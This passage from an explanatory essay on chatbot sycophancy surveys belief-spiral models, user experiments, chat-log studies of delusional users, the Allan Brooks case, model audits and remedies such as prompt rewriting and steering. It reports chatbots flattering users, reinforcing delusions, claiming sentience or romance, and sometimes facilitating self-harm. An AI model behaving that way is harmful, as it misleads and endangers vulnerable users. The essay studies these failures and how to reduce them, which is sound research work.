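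*aH* − 2*r* sinh *H*.

The first term is the feedback from the chatbot. Its strength, *a*, is the product of how strongly the chatbot echoes the user and how strongly the user responds to flattery. The second term pulls the user back toward an even split, at a speed set by *r*. The function sinh *H* is close to *H* when *H* is small but grows exponentially when *H* is large, so the pull is much stronger on extreme beliefs.

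Near an even split, the feedback outweighs the pull when *a* is greater than 2*r*, so the ratio *a*/(2*r*) works like the loop gain, with the same threshold of 1. Below the threshold, the user's belief returns to the middle. Above it, the middle becomes unstable, and a small initial leaning determines whether the user settles into a stable false belief or a stable true one.

A stable false belief need not be extreme. With *r* = 0.5, the threshold is *a* = 1. Solving the equation shows that users settle at 83% confidence when *a* = 1.5 and at 90% when *a* = 2. To settle at 99%, they would need an *a* of almost 11. The model is therefore a better explanation of how someone gets stuck in a mistaken opinion than of how they become certain of it.

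Outside evidence can correct the user's false belief, but only if it is strong enough. Ghosh and colleagues represent this evidence as a steady push toward the truth. With the same *r*, removing the false stable belief takes a push of about 0.33 when *a* is 1.5 and 0.90 when *a* is 2. A weaker push only makes the user slightly less sure. Once a strong push has moved the user to the true side, they stay there after it stops.

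In this model, the facts a truthful but selective chatbot presents add to the feedback, *a*, instead of pushing toward the truth, because they always favor the side the user is on. This matches Chandra and colleagues' finding that requiring truthful statements is not enough. The two models treat informed users differently. Ghosh and colleagues assume that the warning works, so these users barely respond to flattery.

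In both models, the chatbot's sycophancy stays fixed while the user's belief changes. Paul Gallacher's *When Sycophancy Becomes Endogenous* (2026) lets the two change together. *Teacher Knows It Best* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) reports that the chatbot in Gallacher's model becomes more or less sycophantic depending on how satisfied the user is, and that this speeds up spirals. Sycophancy can then develop without anyone setting it in advance.

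Suppose the user's pleasure at being agreed with gradually raises an inventing bot's π from 0.15, where no tipping point exists, to 0.3. The formula now gives a tipping point of 73%. A user who was 80% sure of a falsehood and slowly drifting back to the truth would start drifting away from it again, even though only the bot had changed.

No one has yet measured *a* or *r* in real users, so these models show what kinds of behavior are possible but not how often they occur. The results can also depend heavily on the chosen settings. In the main simulation of *Teacher Knows It Best*, users adopt the false belief twice as fast as they leave it. Without a chatbot, they would settle at 67% confidence in it, and the chatbot raises this to about 77%.

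### What the models leave out

Starting users at 50% belief is odd when the claim is outlandish. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that spirals become rarer when users start out more confident in the truth. With an inventing bot at π = 0.5, a naive user who starts at 50% belief in the falsehood has a 31% chance of eventually reaching 99%, while one who starts at 8% has about a 0.14% chance. Such small chances could still matter, and Chandra and colleagues quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive: "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people."

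A yes-or-no question can also make the danger look too small. At π = 1, half of the users end up with the right answer by luck. If a question had ten equally plausible answers and the bot supported whichever one the user voiced, only one user in ten would end up right. But open questions also allow partial agreement, which the simulated bot cannot express. A chatbot can tell a user that vaccines have side effects without supporting the view that they are dangerous.

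**Outside evidence** may be the most important omission. Suppose the user also sees one independent fact per round, as reliable as those the bot draws. The tipping point for an inventing bot then rises to 0.4 + 0.2/π, and the lowest rate at which a tipping point exists doubles from 1/6 to 1/3. For a truthful bot, that lowest rate doubles from about 0.42 to 0.83. Someone who reads the news and talks to friends between messages is therefore much harder to tip than someone who relies on the chatbot alone.

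This protection weakens if other people share the user's error or repeat it. In *Teacher Knows It Best*, each user also conforms to their social contacts. A few well-connected "teachers" learn the truth and ignore social pressure. In the simulations, they freed a network that otherwise stayed stuck in error. Ghosh and colleagues found that when teachers start out as mistaken as everyone else, a few who learn quickly work better than many who learn slowly. Under their formula, the reverse is true if the teachers start close enough to the truth.

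In *The Sycophancy Externality*, Konigsberg (2026) extends Chandra and colleagues' model by adding a friend who talks to the user afterwards and takes everything the user reports as honest evidence. Informed users almost never became deluded, but they affected their friends' beliefs 85% to 95% as much as naive users did. Konigsberg concludes that informed users' moderate-sounding views carry a hidden bias. Limiting the bot to true facts cut the effect on friends by about 85%.

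The comparison with naive users depends on how Konigsberg measures the effect. He compares the friend's belief with what it would have been if the user had talked to an impartial bot, so knowledge the friend never received counts as distortion. Suppose the bot always invents facts to please. Half of the naive users become sure of the truth and half of the falsehood, while informed users stay at 50% confidence in the truth. On average, both groups leave their friends at 50%. Users who learned the truth from an impartial bot would bring their friends to about 65% after ten messages. Much of what informed users pass on may therefore be ignorance rather than delusion, though ignorance can also lead to bad decisions.

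**Real outcomes** are missing too. A user who acts on a belief often learns something about it, and a clear result can outweigh many messages. Suppose a test that is right 95% of the time contradicts the falsehood. A user who was 90% sure of the falsehood should fall to 32%. With an inventing bot at π = 0.5, that is well below the tipping point of 60%, so later messages will tend to push them further toward the truth. A user who was 99% sure should fall only to 84%, still above the tipping point, so later messages will tend to restore the false belief.

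Early evidence therefore has more effect than late evidence. Madsen and colleagues found the same in their simulated echo chambers. When they broadcast the truth to every agent at regular intervals, fewer agents ended up with extreme beliefs, but each broadcast had less effect than the one before because the agents had become surer. Making a fifth of the agents seek out opposing views had even less effect, reducing the similarity of connected agents' beliefs by only about 2%.

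**Leaving the chat** limits how far a belief can move in one simulated conversation. A user who starts at 50% needs at least twelve rounds to reach 99%, so one who stops after ten can't get there. A user who returns the next day starts from the belief they left with. If users quit when the bot disagrees with them, the longest conversations will be the ones in which it mostly agreed, and spirals will be more common in long conversations than in the population as a whole. But if agreement bores or annoys people, as it slightly did in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, leaving will protect some of those most at risk.

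Finally, the simulated bot has no memory. It responds only to the user's latest statement and is equally likely to be sycophantic in every round. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* found that conversations with almost the same overall level of a harmful behavior could develop very differently from turn to turn, which a constant π can't reproduce. Mehta and colleagues studied the chat logs of people who had experienced delusions and estimated that the largest accumulated influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. Such a chatbot might keep supporting a delusion after its user began to doubt it, whereas Chandra and colleagues' bot would start supporting the doubt as soon as the user voiced it.

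## What happens over many rounds

There is much less evidence about how repeated chatbot use changes the beliefs of real people than of simulated users, because real people take days or weeks to exchange the hundred messages that a simulation can run in an instant. The clearest demonstration that people and an AI system can amplify each other's errors comes from a laboratory task about faces, in which the system did not flatter participants.

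### A bias that grows through training data

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but participants answered "more sad" 53.1% of the time, a small bias that shrank with practice.

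The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers, then had 50 new people work with it. On each of 300 trials, the participants answered, saw the network's answer, and could then change their own.

| | Sets judged "more sad" |
|---|---|
| First group of people | 53.1% |
| Network trained on their answers | 65.3% |
| New people before working with the network | 49.9% |
| New people while working with it, on average | 56.3% |
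| The same people in the last block of trials | 61.4% |

The last two rows count only answers people gave before seeing the network's answer to the same faces, so people had learned the bias and were applying it themselves.

The network exaggerated the bias because it learned from unreliable answers, only 63% of which were correct. When a picture is a poor guide to which answer people will give, a network trained to predict their answers does best by choosing the more common one. Glickman and Sharot tested this with artificial labels. A network trained on random labels, 53% of them "more sad", answered "more sad" every time. Another, trained on accurate labels with the same 3-point bias, reproduced that bias without increasing it.

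The bias did not grow when people took the network's place. People who had studied the first group's answers judged 54.8% of new sets "more sad", about the same as the first group. Participants who then worked with these people's answers showed no significant change.

This was partly because the human answers contained less bias to learn. Participants also treated advice differently when they thought it came from AI. Some groups were misinformed about whether their advisor was an AI, which helps separate the two effects. The table shows how often participants changed their answers when the advisor disagreed with them.

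| | Told it was AI | Told it was a person |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from the network | 32.7% | 16.8% |
| Answers from people | 31.8% | 11.3% |

One pass through the loop roughly doubled the bias, from 3.1 points in the first group to an average of 6.3 in the new one, which suggests a loop gain of about 2. But if the first group's answers had been accurate apart from their bias, the network would have passed on 3 points instead of 15. People who absorbed the same share of the network's bias as before, about 40%, would then have ended up with just over 1 point, so the loop would have reduced the bias. The experiment also covered only one pass, because the new group's answers never went back into the network.

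An accurate system improved people's judgment in the same gradual way. In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of dots were moving to the right and worked with three simple algorithms. After they worked with an algorithm that was always correct, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. After they worked with one that overestimated by about 25 points, their bias rose from 0.6 to 2.7. These two algorithms influenced participants equally, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

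Glickman and Sharot found a similar effect with Stable Diffusion, a commercial image generator. After 100 people saw its pictures of financial managers, 85% of which showed White men, they became more likely to pick White men as probable financial managers.

This loop runs through training data and involves no sycophancy. The network's advice did not depend on what its current user had said, but it still contained errors learned from earlier users. Removing sycophancy from a chatbot would therefore not stop this loop or the one in Qiu and colleagues' lock-in hypothesis.

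### Trials lasting days or weeks

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports a three-week trial that directly tested repeated flattery. The researchers assigned 1,364 Americans to a version of GPT-4o that affirmed their views, one that stayed neutral, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters. The topics involved possibly unwise actions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so flattery could do harm.

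Among people using the affirming version, certainty stayed flat or fell slightly from one session to the next, whereas it should have risen if agreement compounded. These participants were more certain than those whose chatbot challenged them, but not significantly more than those with the neutral one. After three weeks, they were no less intellectually humble than the neutral group. They also did not rate themselves significantly further above average than that group did, although participants in Rathje and colleagues' experiments had done so after a single conversation.

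Over three weeks, the affirming chatbot made participants more attached to it but no more certain. Participants felt increasingly understood by both the affirming and the neutral versions, but the increase was steeper with the affirming one. Those who used the affirming version also became almost as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. Their satisfaction with real social interactions was slightly lower than in the neutral group (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people.

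This is good evidence against a general tendency for flattered users to become more and more sure of themselves, but weaker evidence against spirals, which require the same belief to come up repeatedly. The chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations, and participants chose from 16 topics, so successive ratings of certainty probably concerned different topics.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial on a related trait. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked every weekday to a version of Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) that the researchers had made more or less eager to form a relationship. At first, participants found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the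 difference was 4 points. Over the same period, participants became sadder at the prospect of losing their chatbot, more so with relationship-seeking versions.

Warmth is different from sycophancy, but the result matters for the slow loop. A company that relied on first impressions would overestimate how much people will like a warm chatbot after a month, and one that relied on whether users came back might not notice that they were enjoying it less. Participants also liked moderately relationship-seeking versions best, which resembles the bliss point Conlon and Schwardmann proposed for sycophancy.

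In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships for five days. Some chatbots remembered earlier conversations, some had a profile from a questionnaire, and some knew nothing about the user. How competent and useful people thought the AI was, and how close they felt to it, changed mainly with repeated use, whether or not the chatbot was personalized. Without the unpersonalized chatbots for comparison, the researchers might have attributed these changes to memory.

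Other long trials measured different outcomes. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), for example, measured outcomes such as loneliness and emotional dependence in 981 people over four weeks. None of these four trials tracked a person's confidence in one mistaken belief over repeated conversations with a sycophantic model.

### Nineteen people's chat logs

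Mehta and colleagues point out that it would be unethical to deliberately draw people into a delusion for an experiment, so researchers study people who have already had one. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) obtained the logs that Mehta and colleagues also analyzed. Some participants responded to a survey about harm from chatbots. Others came through journalists or the Human Line Project, a support organization for people harmed by AI. The researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion, which left the 19 people. Where the model was known, they mostly used GPT-4o.

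The team read samples of the logs and developed 28 codes for what users and chatbots did, such as "the user expresses isolation" or "the chatbot claims to be sentient". The team then used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to apply the codes to every message. When people checked a sample of the messages the model had flagged, they disagreed with about a third of its labels, so the reported rates may be too high.

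More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic by this method. The chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas in 37.5% of messages, and summarized what the user had just said in 36.3%. The researchers count such summaries as sycophancy, but good listeners also summarize, and doing so needn't involve any shift toward the user's view. The study didn't include ordinary users' logs for comparison, so it can't show whether chatbots flattered these 19 people more than anyone else.

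Moore and colleagues also found that after a message in which either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Conversations also tended to last longer after the chatbot had claimed to be sentient. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same within its next three messages and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience.

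These claims may have kept people talking, but people already absorbed in a conversation may also have been more likely to turn it toward love and consciousness. Moore and colleagues accept both explanations. Two of the 19 people wrote or received almost half of all the messages, so they also have a large influence on the totals.

When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help 56.4% of the time, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm 9.9% of the time.

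### Allan Brooks checks with ChatGPT

The best-documented case is that of Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter who lives near Toronto. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman used his chat log to reconstruct it in the New York Times in August 2025. Brooks began by asking ChatGPT about pi. Over three weeks and about 300 hours, he came to believe that he and ChatGPT had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet.

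Before warning anyone about his supposed discovery, Brooks checked it, as a careful person might. He asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, in effect asking whether it was only flattering him, and it kept reassuring him. He then wrote to security experts and government agencies, but few replied. Eventually he described the discovery to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was real at close to zero, and he stopped believing in it.

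Brooks was right to check, but he needed an independent source. In the running example, agreement from three independent models would multiply the user's odds by 64 (4 × 4 × 4). Fifty reassurances from one conversation may provide no more evidence than the first, and the first provides none if the model would also have praised a worthless discovery.

Mehta and colleagues' estimates suggest why repeated checks fail. On average, a chatbot's own earlier delusional messages roughly tripled the odds that its next message would endorse a delusion, while the user's earlier delusional messages raised those odds by about a quarter. When a user asks whether an idea is any good, a model that has called it brilliant many times still has that praise in its context. The model is staying consistent with itself more than deferring to the user, so it could pass a test for sycophancy in short conversations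 and still fail a user like Brooks in a long one.

### Does the model lead or follow?

The main rival explanation is that these people were already vulnerable and would have become deluded anyway. Delusions have long featured the technology of the day. Moore and colleagues cite a 1919 paper about patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them. On this view, the chatbot supplies the content of the delusion, as a radio or television might once have done, and echoes it, but does not cause the illness.

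Dohnány and colleagues argue that users' vulnerability plays a large role. People with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence. Isolated people may use chatbots more and have fewer friends to contradict them, and socially anxious people may prefer a companion that can't reject them. Two of them report seeing similar dynamics in their own patients with emerging psychosis or mania. But Dohnány and colleagues argue that neither the user nor the chatbot would produce the danger alone.

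Researchers illustrated this feedback loop with 300 simulated conversations in which GPT-4o-mini played both the user and the chatbot. Each side's paranoia increased the other's. The researchers had instructed both sides how paranoid to be at the start, so the result shows that the model can be drawn into such an exchange but provides little evidence about people.

The tipping point in Chandra and colleagues' simulation shows how both accounts could be partly right. The bot's sycophancy determines that point, and a person's vulnerability affects how close they start to it. Someone who is 70% sure that strangers are watching them would drift back toward the truth with a mildly sycophantic bot and away from it with a more sycophantic one.

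Hill and Freedman report that Brooks had no history of mental illness, which is some evidence against the view that only people with a diagnosis are at risk. But this is a single case, and it could have been a first episode of mental illness. In the three-week trial with GPT-4o, the effects on ordinary users were no larger among people with weaker social ties or more trust in AI. The trial probably included few people prone to delusions, so it provides little evidence about them.

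### The same user with different models

Two studies with simulated users suggest that different models respond differently to the same user, which would be unlikely if models only followed the user.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion*, an audit published in April 2026, tested ChatGPT in 56 conversations of 20 turns, with Moonshot's model Kimi K2 playing a suggestible user. Each conversation began with one of 14 messages about subjects such as conspiracies, signs of mania and homemade science. Research assistants copied the user's messages into ChatGPT by hand and graded its replies. In the ordinary chat interface, ChatGPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behavior per turn as ChatGPT-5, though ChatGPT-5 still rarely pushed back. The harmful behavior included sycophancy, escalation and reinforcement of delusions.

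The audit also found that a model's behavior can change while its name stays the same. When the auditors repeated their tests through the same API two months later, the results reversed. This makes it risky to use any such test to explain what happened to a particular user months earlier.

Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delusion*, isolated the effect of a user's delusion. They built 30 simulated users from reports of 40 real cases and ran each in two versions. Both versions grew more distressed over 16 turns and finally mentioned harming themselves or others, but only one held a delusion, such as the belief that the chatbot was sentient.

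With deluded users, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed the delusion to some degree in fewer than 5% of turns. Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) did so in 41%, and three smaller open models in 53% to 61%. The smaller models were also less likely to direct users to help when they were deluded as well as distressed. In the final, most dangerous phase, OLMo 3 7B directed deluded users to help in 8.3% of turns, compared with 37.2% for users who were only distressed. When asked to rate the user's distress, the models recognized it almost equally well whether or not the user was deluded.

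The failure seems to build up over turns in which the model leaves the user's premise unchallenged. In conversations with deluded users, longer runs of such turns were associated with fewer attempts to direct the user to help (a correlation of −0.44). With users who were only distressed, longer runs were associated with slightly more attempts (+0.26). Aquilina and colleagues hypothesize that each unchallenged premise adds to a "narrative debt" that makes it harder for the model to change course. But some models may be more inclined both to accept premises and to offer no help, which would also produce the negative correlation.

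Both studies suggest that a chatbot does more than reflect its user's views, because changing the model made a large difference while the simulated user's instructions stayed the same. They can't show that a real person would have recovered with a better model, since a simulated user's beliefs depend on its instructions.

### How common, and what would have happened otherwise

Logs that researchers selected because something went wrong can't show how often it goes wrong. Nineteen cases among hundreds of millions of users could mean that spirals are extremely rare or that most go unreported. Moore and colleagues cite a search of psychiatrists' notes that found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role, but that figure can't give a rate for chatbot users in general.

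Selected logs are also weak evidence about warning signs. All 19 people discussed subjects such as awakening or consciousness with their chatbots, but many other people presumably do so without harm, and the sample doesn't include their logs. AI companies have the records needed for a comparison, and Moore and colleagues ask them to share anonymized cases, including borderline ones, with researchers.

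The logs also can't show what would have happened without the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 10,000 users are vulnerable, and that ten of those 100 and nobody else become deluded while using a sycophantic chatbot. If only five of the 100 would have become deluded without the chatbot, it caused half of the cases. If all ten would have, it caused none. The logs could look the same either way, so the rival explanation isn't established by the fact that all ten people were vulnerable, even though that seems to support it. Separating the two possibilities requires data on similar people who used a less sycophantic chatbot or none.

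## What breaks the loop

Some of the people in those logs might have done better with a less sycophantic chatbot. Developers can try to build one, but users can also change how they ask for advice, and companies can change what they reward.

Cutting any one link would stop the slow loop, but some cuts would help more than others. If a company stopped training on user approval, its existing model would remain just as sycophantic and keep withholding objections. If the model stopped favoring the user's view, the later steps in the loop would have nothing to amplify. Helping people make better decisions with a sycophantic model would not stop the loop unless those decisions also changed how they rate the model.

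### Keeping the user's view from the model

A model can't copy an opinion it hasn't seen. In the running example, hiding the user's answer reduces the copying rate to zero and makes the advice 80% accurate again. The user can still weigh their own opinion against the model's answer afterwards. The model does need the evidence behind the opinion, so a cardiologist who withholds her diagnosis should still share the test results.

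Few people ask for advice so neutrally. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) tested whether software could reword people's requests to be more neutral. They took 40 yes-or-no questions with no clear answer, such as whether couples who share a mother tongue have stronger bonds, and reworded each as a plain statement, a belief ("I believe that...") and a conviction ("I am convinced that..."). They also included negated versions and versions about what "the user" believes. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each of the 440 prompts ten times. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 then scored the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 15.

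Replies to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy, far below replies to everything else. Compared with a plain statement, a stated belief more than doubled the odds of a higher score, and a stated conviction raised them only about a tenth further. Dubois and colleagues conclude that sycophancy rises with the user's certainty. But a plain statement is, if anything, more certain than one that starts with "I believe", so part of the effect may come from mentioning a person who holds the view.

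They then compared ways of handling statements. The table converts their estimates into odds.

| What happens to the user's statement | Odds of a higher sycophancy score, divided by |
|---|---|
| The model gets an instruction not to be sycophantic | 1.9 |
| The model rewrites the statement as a question, then answers it | 2.6 |
| A second model rewrites it and passes on only the question | 5.4 |

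The last method probably works best because the answering model never receives the original wording. Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" reduced sycophancy less than telling the model not to be sycophantic. The choice of model mattered about as much as the best rewriting method. Across all the experiments, the odds of a higher score were about 4.8 times as high for GPT-4o as for GPT-5.

Some of the improvement comes from the measure itself, because a reply can hardly agree too much with someone who has taken no position. Most scores were also already low, with a median of 1. The experiment used single messages and no real users, so it didn't test whether people would like the replies or make better decisions because of them.

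Rewriting also has drawbacks. Someone who writes that they're convinced their treatment is failing may want comfort or practical help rather than an essay on whether such treatments work. Dubois and colleagues warn that rewriting could subtly change a person's meaning, especially in medical conversations, or produce evasive answers when someone needs clear guidance.

A neutral question also protects only the first answer from the user's opinion. If the user objects to that answer, the objection reveals their opinion to the model. Stored notes about the user may have revealed it already, and such notes made several of the models that Jain and colleagues tested more agreeable. The survival rankings give another reason for caution, because people who had practiced leaving out their assumptions still got advice containing the same share of their wrong items.

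### Training a model to hold its ground

Developers can try to make a model's advice more independent of what users believe. One method, consistency training, teaches a model to give the same response whether or not a prompt contains an irrelevant cue, such as the user's opinion. According to a Google DeepMind post from November 2025, listed on the forum GreaterWrong, this method helped limit sycophancy in Gemini 2.5 Flash.

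Another method, steering, changes the model's internal activity while it answers. Researchers find a pattern of activity that distinguishes sycophantic replies from others, then push the model away from that pattern. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) found that steering worked best in a few attention heads in the model's middle layers. Attention heads move information between parts of a text.

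Both methods risk over-correction, in which the model resists users who are right. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured this in four small open models in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. When a model had answered correctly, the researchers suggested a wrong answer and asked, "Are you sure?" When it had answered wrongly, they gave it a reference note supporting the right answer. A good advisor should keep its answer in the first case and change it in the second.

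Ma and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) on pairs of better and worse replies. Before this training, the model gave up 70.5% of its correct answers under pressure and corrected 60.7% of its wrong ones when given evidence. Some versions learned only to resist pressure, while others also learned to accept evidence. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Type of question | Yielding, resist only | Updating, resist only | Yielding, both | Updating, both |
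|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| Obscure facts | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| Fact-checking | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| Math problems | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

The version that learned only to resist pressure lost more than it gained on fact-checking. It would give more right answers overall only if users wrongly pushed back at least 1.6 times as often as they offered good evidence of a mistake. This version would have appeared successful on a test that measured only whether it yielded.

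Training on both goals worked better, but it failed to improve both behaviors together in 7 of 16 comparisons across the four models. Qwen3 had the worst results. It yielded only 17.1% of the time before training, and training it to resist pressure made it yield more often on all four types of question.

Ma and colleagues think the trade-off arises because the two behaviors share mechanisms inside the model. The components that drive them overlap substantially, and their steering directions partly align. When the researchers removed the overlap between the directions, steering became modestly more selective in some models.

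*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), released in October, found a similar pattern. In some of its tests, a model answered a question wrongly and someone then asserted the right answer. Across open models and several remedies, the rate at which a model accepted these corrections had a correlation of 0.90 with its rate of sycophancy. A remedy that only lowers both rates together makes a model less likely to change its answer, without making it better at distinguishing valid corrections from false claims.

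A more capable model may avoid some of this trade-off. On science questions in the memory tests, GPT-5.2 was far more likely to switch to the user's answer when the user was right than when the user was wrong. It had no anti-sycophancy training beyond whatever OpenAI had already done, but its results show that a model can defer selectively.

Making a model more certain of its answers probably won't be enough to break the loop. Yao and colleagues found that when an objection named an alternative answer, most post-trained models abandoned firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. The models had some information about which answers to defend but did not use it.

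Much sycophancy is present before preference training, so developers may also need to intervene earlier. *Don't Blame The Preferences* recommends starting with the choice of pre-training and fine-tuning data. It scored the data from every training stage against an internal signature of sycophancy, which could help developers find examples to remove. But an example that looks harmless on its own can still contribute to sycophancy, as OLMo 3's preference pairs did.

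### Helping users discount agreement

If the model keeps favoring the user's view, the user could learn to give its agreement less weight. The best-tested way to prevent unearned confidence is to show people evidence chosen without regard to their guess, like the random sequences in the number puzzle. A chatbot could do something similar by searching for evidence on a question before learning which answer the user favors. It would have to find relevant facts, since most facts drawn at random about a job offer would be useless.

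A chatbot could also answer each question twice, once with the user's opinion in the prompt and once without, and report whether its answer changed. In the running example, the model that copies half the time agrees with the user on 78 questions. This check would reveal that, without seeing the user's opinion, the model would have disagreed on 22 of them. The user is right on only 6 of those 22. A user who switched to the model's original answer on all 22, and also accepted its open objections, would again get 80 questions right.

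Researchers already measure models in this way. *SWAY* (2026), for example, takes a counterfactual approach, comparing a model's answers when only the wording around a question changes. MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* describes related proposals from Jain and colleagues to flag replies that agree too much and let users limit personalization in long conversations. These are recommendations, and the benefit to users has so far only been calculated. Generating the second answer also takes extra computing, and a company might be reluctant to advertise that its chatbot would have answered differently.

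A warning takes much less effort but is hard to get right. In Chandra and colleagues' simulations, users who understood sycophancy spiraled far less often than naive users, but some still did. Real users know less than the simulated ones, and they can't work out from a general warning that "AI can be sycophantic" how much to discount any particular reply.

Warnings can also make people discount a model's objections when they should discount only its agreement. In the running example, a user who ignores the copying model altogether gets 60 answers right, while one who ignores its agreement but follows its objections gets 70. A useful warning would therefore be that agreement may mean little but an objection deserves attention. Participants in the political experiments did roughly the opposite.

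### Deciding before asking

Users could record their own answer, preferably with reasons, before they see the AI's, as participants do in many experiments on AI advice. This would give them something to compare the advice with, and it could also make them think. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that people who use AI from the start show less brain activity than people who work alone first.

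A person who has committed to an answer may defend it even when the model correctly objects. The user who accepts three-quarters of the independent model's correct objections finishes with 82 right answers, but would finish with 74 if commitment reduced that share to half.

That is still better than the 71 right answers users get when they tell their answer to a model that copies it half the time. Writing an answer down privately could therefore help even if it made people much more stubborn. If they wrote it down and then showed it to the copying model, they would have both problems and get 67 right.

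The usual experiments can't easily show how much less willing people are to change an answer once they have committed to it, because every participant commits to one. In *More Isn't Always Better*, for instance, all 348 participants made a prediction and rated their confidence before seeing any advice. Measuring the effect would require a second group that saw the advice before making a prediction.

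Designers can go further with cognitive forcing, which adds steps that make people think before they accept advice. A program might delay its answer or ask the user to consider an alternative. Holstein and colleagues list forcing functions, explanations and training among several remedies with promising results, but note that over-reliance persists. These steps mainly target people who accept an AI's mistakes too quickly. When a sycophantic model repeats the user's own mistake, the user has already thought about the answer and believes it, so a delay alone may do little. Asking for the best argument against the answer seems more promising.

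### Paying for independent work

Holstein and colleagues argue that people may rely too much on AI because thinking takes effort. Suppose someone earns 6 pence for each right answer, loses nothing for a wrong one, and counts the effort of working out an answer as a cost of 1 penny. If they are right 90% of the time alone, they earn an average of 4.4 pence per answer after that cost. Accepting the AI's answer earns them more as long as the AI is right at least 74% of the time, so it is rational for them to defer to an AI that is less accurate than they are.

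The researchers tested a remedy with 180 people, who identified objects in 30 distorted photographs with help from an image classifier. Participants could see how confident the classifier was and had five minutes for the whole task. Everyone could earn at most £1.80, but the payments differed:

| Payment scheme | Any right answer | Extra for a right answer without the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3p + 3p | None |
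| Static bonus | 3p | 3p on every image |
| Dynamic bonus | 3p | 6p on images where the AI was unsure |

The dynamic bonus reduced over-reliance and improved the final answers. The static bonus encouraged people to chase the reward at the expense of accuracy, because it can pay more to ignore better advice. In the running example, a user who is right 60% of the time earns an average of 2.6 pence under the static scheme by working alone, after the cost of effort, and 2.4 pence by accepting the answer of a model that is right 80% of the time.

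The classifier in this experiment never saw the participants' answers, so it could not be sycophantic. The dynamic bonus depends on the AI's confidence to show where people should do their own work. If a chatbot sounded more confident when it agreed with its user, the bonus would disappear in the cases where the user most needed to check. An employer could avoid this by basing bonuses on the confidence of a model that hadn't seen the employee's answer, but someone asking for advice at home has no employer to pay them a bonus.

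### Asking several advisors

A second opinion helps if it doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. *More Isn't Always Better* gave people advice from one, three or five AI systems on whether someone earned more than $50,000, would reoffend or would want a second date. Each system was a simple decision tree that was right on exactly 70% of the test cases, and GPT-4o put the tree's reasoning into words.

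Three advisors made people more accurate than one, but five brought no further improvement. If the advisors, which were decision trees, had made unrelated errors, a majority of three would have been right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. Trees trained on the same cases probably share many errors, so a bigger panel would help less than that. People also struggled to combine the advice, relying too much on near-unanimous panels and becoming confused when a panel was widely split. A single dissenter reduced the pressure to conform.

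None of the trees was given the participant's opinion. Most people who consult several chatbots will probably paste the same message, including their opinion, into each one, and that can undo most of the benefit of consulting several. The table shows the running example with three models that make independent errors and each copy the user half the time.

| | One independent model | Three independent models | Three copying models |
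|---|---|---|---|
| Majority advice that is right | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Questions on which all agree with the user | 56% | 31% | 52% |
| User's confidence then, if they think the advice independent | 86% | 99% | 99% |
| Share of those answers that are right | 86% | 99% | 84% |

Three models that know the user's opinion give worse advice than one that doesn't. They also create more false confidence, because a user who takes their unanimous support at face value will be 99% sure but wrong about one time in six. Real models also share training data and misconceptions, which would make unanimous panels even less reliable.

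Allan Brooks escaped the delusion he had developed with ChatGPT by describing his supposed discovery to Gemini, which suggests that a second model can help even when it learns the user's view. Gemini's context contained none of ChatGPT's earlier praise, and that probably helped Brooks more than adding two more chatbots to the original conversation would have.

### Changing what the company rewards

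None of the remedies so far changes what a company learns from its users' ratings. If those ratings still favor agreement, preference training can undo a repair. In the earlier example of raters who slightly favored agreement, if developers cut a model's rate of agreement to 10% and then repeated the same training on that model, the rate would rise to 45% after one round and 86% after two.

A company could ask users to rate advice after they know how it turned out, which would favor the more accurate model. It would have to exclude ratings given before then, because including them can still favor a model that copies the user.

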